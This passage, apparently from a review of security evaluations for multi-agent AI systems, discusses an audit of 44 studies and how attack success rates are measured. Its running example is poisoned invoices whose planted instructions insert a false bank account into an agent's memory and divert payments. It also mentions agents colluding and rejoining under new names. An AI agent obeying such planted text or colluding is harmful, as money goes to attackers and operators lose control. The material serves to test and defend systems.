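3. *Repair the records.* It corrects the entries and processes the affected invoices again, with transfers disabled. It also asks the bank to recall any money already sent.
4. *Verify the result.* It confirms that no open order or supplier record contains an unverified account, then runs ordinary invoices to see whether an agent brings the false one back.

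Few studies test these steps directly. Most end once the defence has blocked the attack or isolated the compromised agent, so they do not show whether the company could safely resume work.

### What 44 evaluations compared

Yang and colleagues audited 44 works whose main purpose is to evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of these, 42 test an attack or failure, but only 16 also test a defence.

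Twenty-one works study attacks for which a comparison with a single agent could show whether interaction makes the attack worse. Only six include that comparison, and the other 15 test only multi-agent systems. Thirty-six works study failures such as collusion, which have no single-agent version, and 12 of these vary the relation between the agents instead. Some works address both kinds of failure and are counted in both groups.

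The set of agents is fixed in 42 of the 44 works audited. The other two let a system create a limited number of agents under one administrator. The audit therefore offers little evidence about an unknown agent that joins through a registry, earns trust, changes its behaviour and returns under a new name after removal. To study these risks, Yang and colleagues recommend tests that include independently managed agents, outside services and persistent memory, and that cover the whole period from an agent's discovery to its removal.

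Better logs would also help explain the results. Twenty works recorded full execution traces, but only one, Agent-BOM, reported an explicit graph of which events depended on which. Even such a graph doesn't prove the cause, so the tester still has to rerun the case without the suspected input.

### Two success rates of 60%

Thirteen of the audited works calculate an attack success rate, but they count different events over different sets of trials. Two hypothetical tests of the invoice system, each using 100 invoices with planted instructions, show why these differences matter.

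| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned invoices sent | 100 | 100 |
| False account reaches the case file | 60 | 20 |
| Money reaches the attacker | 3 | 12 |
| Event counted as success | False account in the file | Money sent to the attacker |
| Trials included in the rate | All 100 | The 20 in which the account reached the file |
| Reported attack success rate | 60/100 = 60% | 12/20 = 60% |

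The company loses money on 3% of the poisoned invoices in test A and 12% in test B. The system in test B resists the planted text better at entry but fails more often afterwards, so it needs a stronger payment check. The system in test A most needs protection for its case file. The 60% figure shared by both tests does not show the difference in losses or where to intervene.

Real results can differ in the same way. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) tested 16 attacks through e-mails and calendar invitations on agents without an active defence. On average, the harmful text entered memory in 98% of cases, and a later harmless request activated it at an average rate of 60%. Another paper could report either number as the attack success rate.

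Yang and colleagues recommend stating whether a rate refers to agents, messages or complete runs, and defining exactly what counts as success. For attacks that spread, they also recommend reporting results for each stage and, separately, performance on harmless tasks.

Measuring only complete attacks would create another problem, as *Hidden in Memory* explains. If an agent rarely stores the harmful text, too few trials reach the later stages to show whether it would act on a stored entry. The paper therefore tested those stages with a standard set of poisoned memories. These tests can reveal a weakness behind a strong first defence, but the resulting rate assumes that the attacker has already got past that defence. The invoice company would need both kinds of test. It would send poisoned attachments through the whole system to estimate its losses, and place false entries directly in the case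 file to see whether the payment check still works when the mail reader fails.
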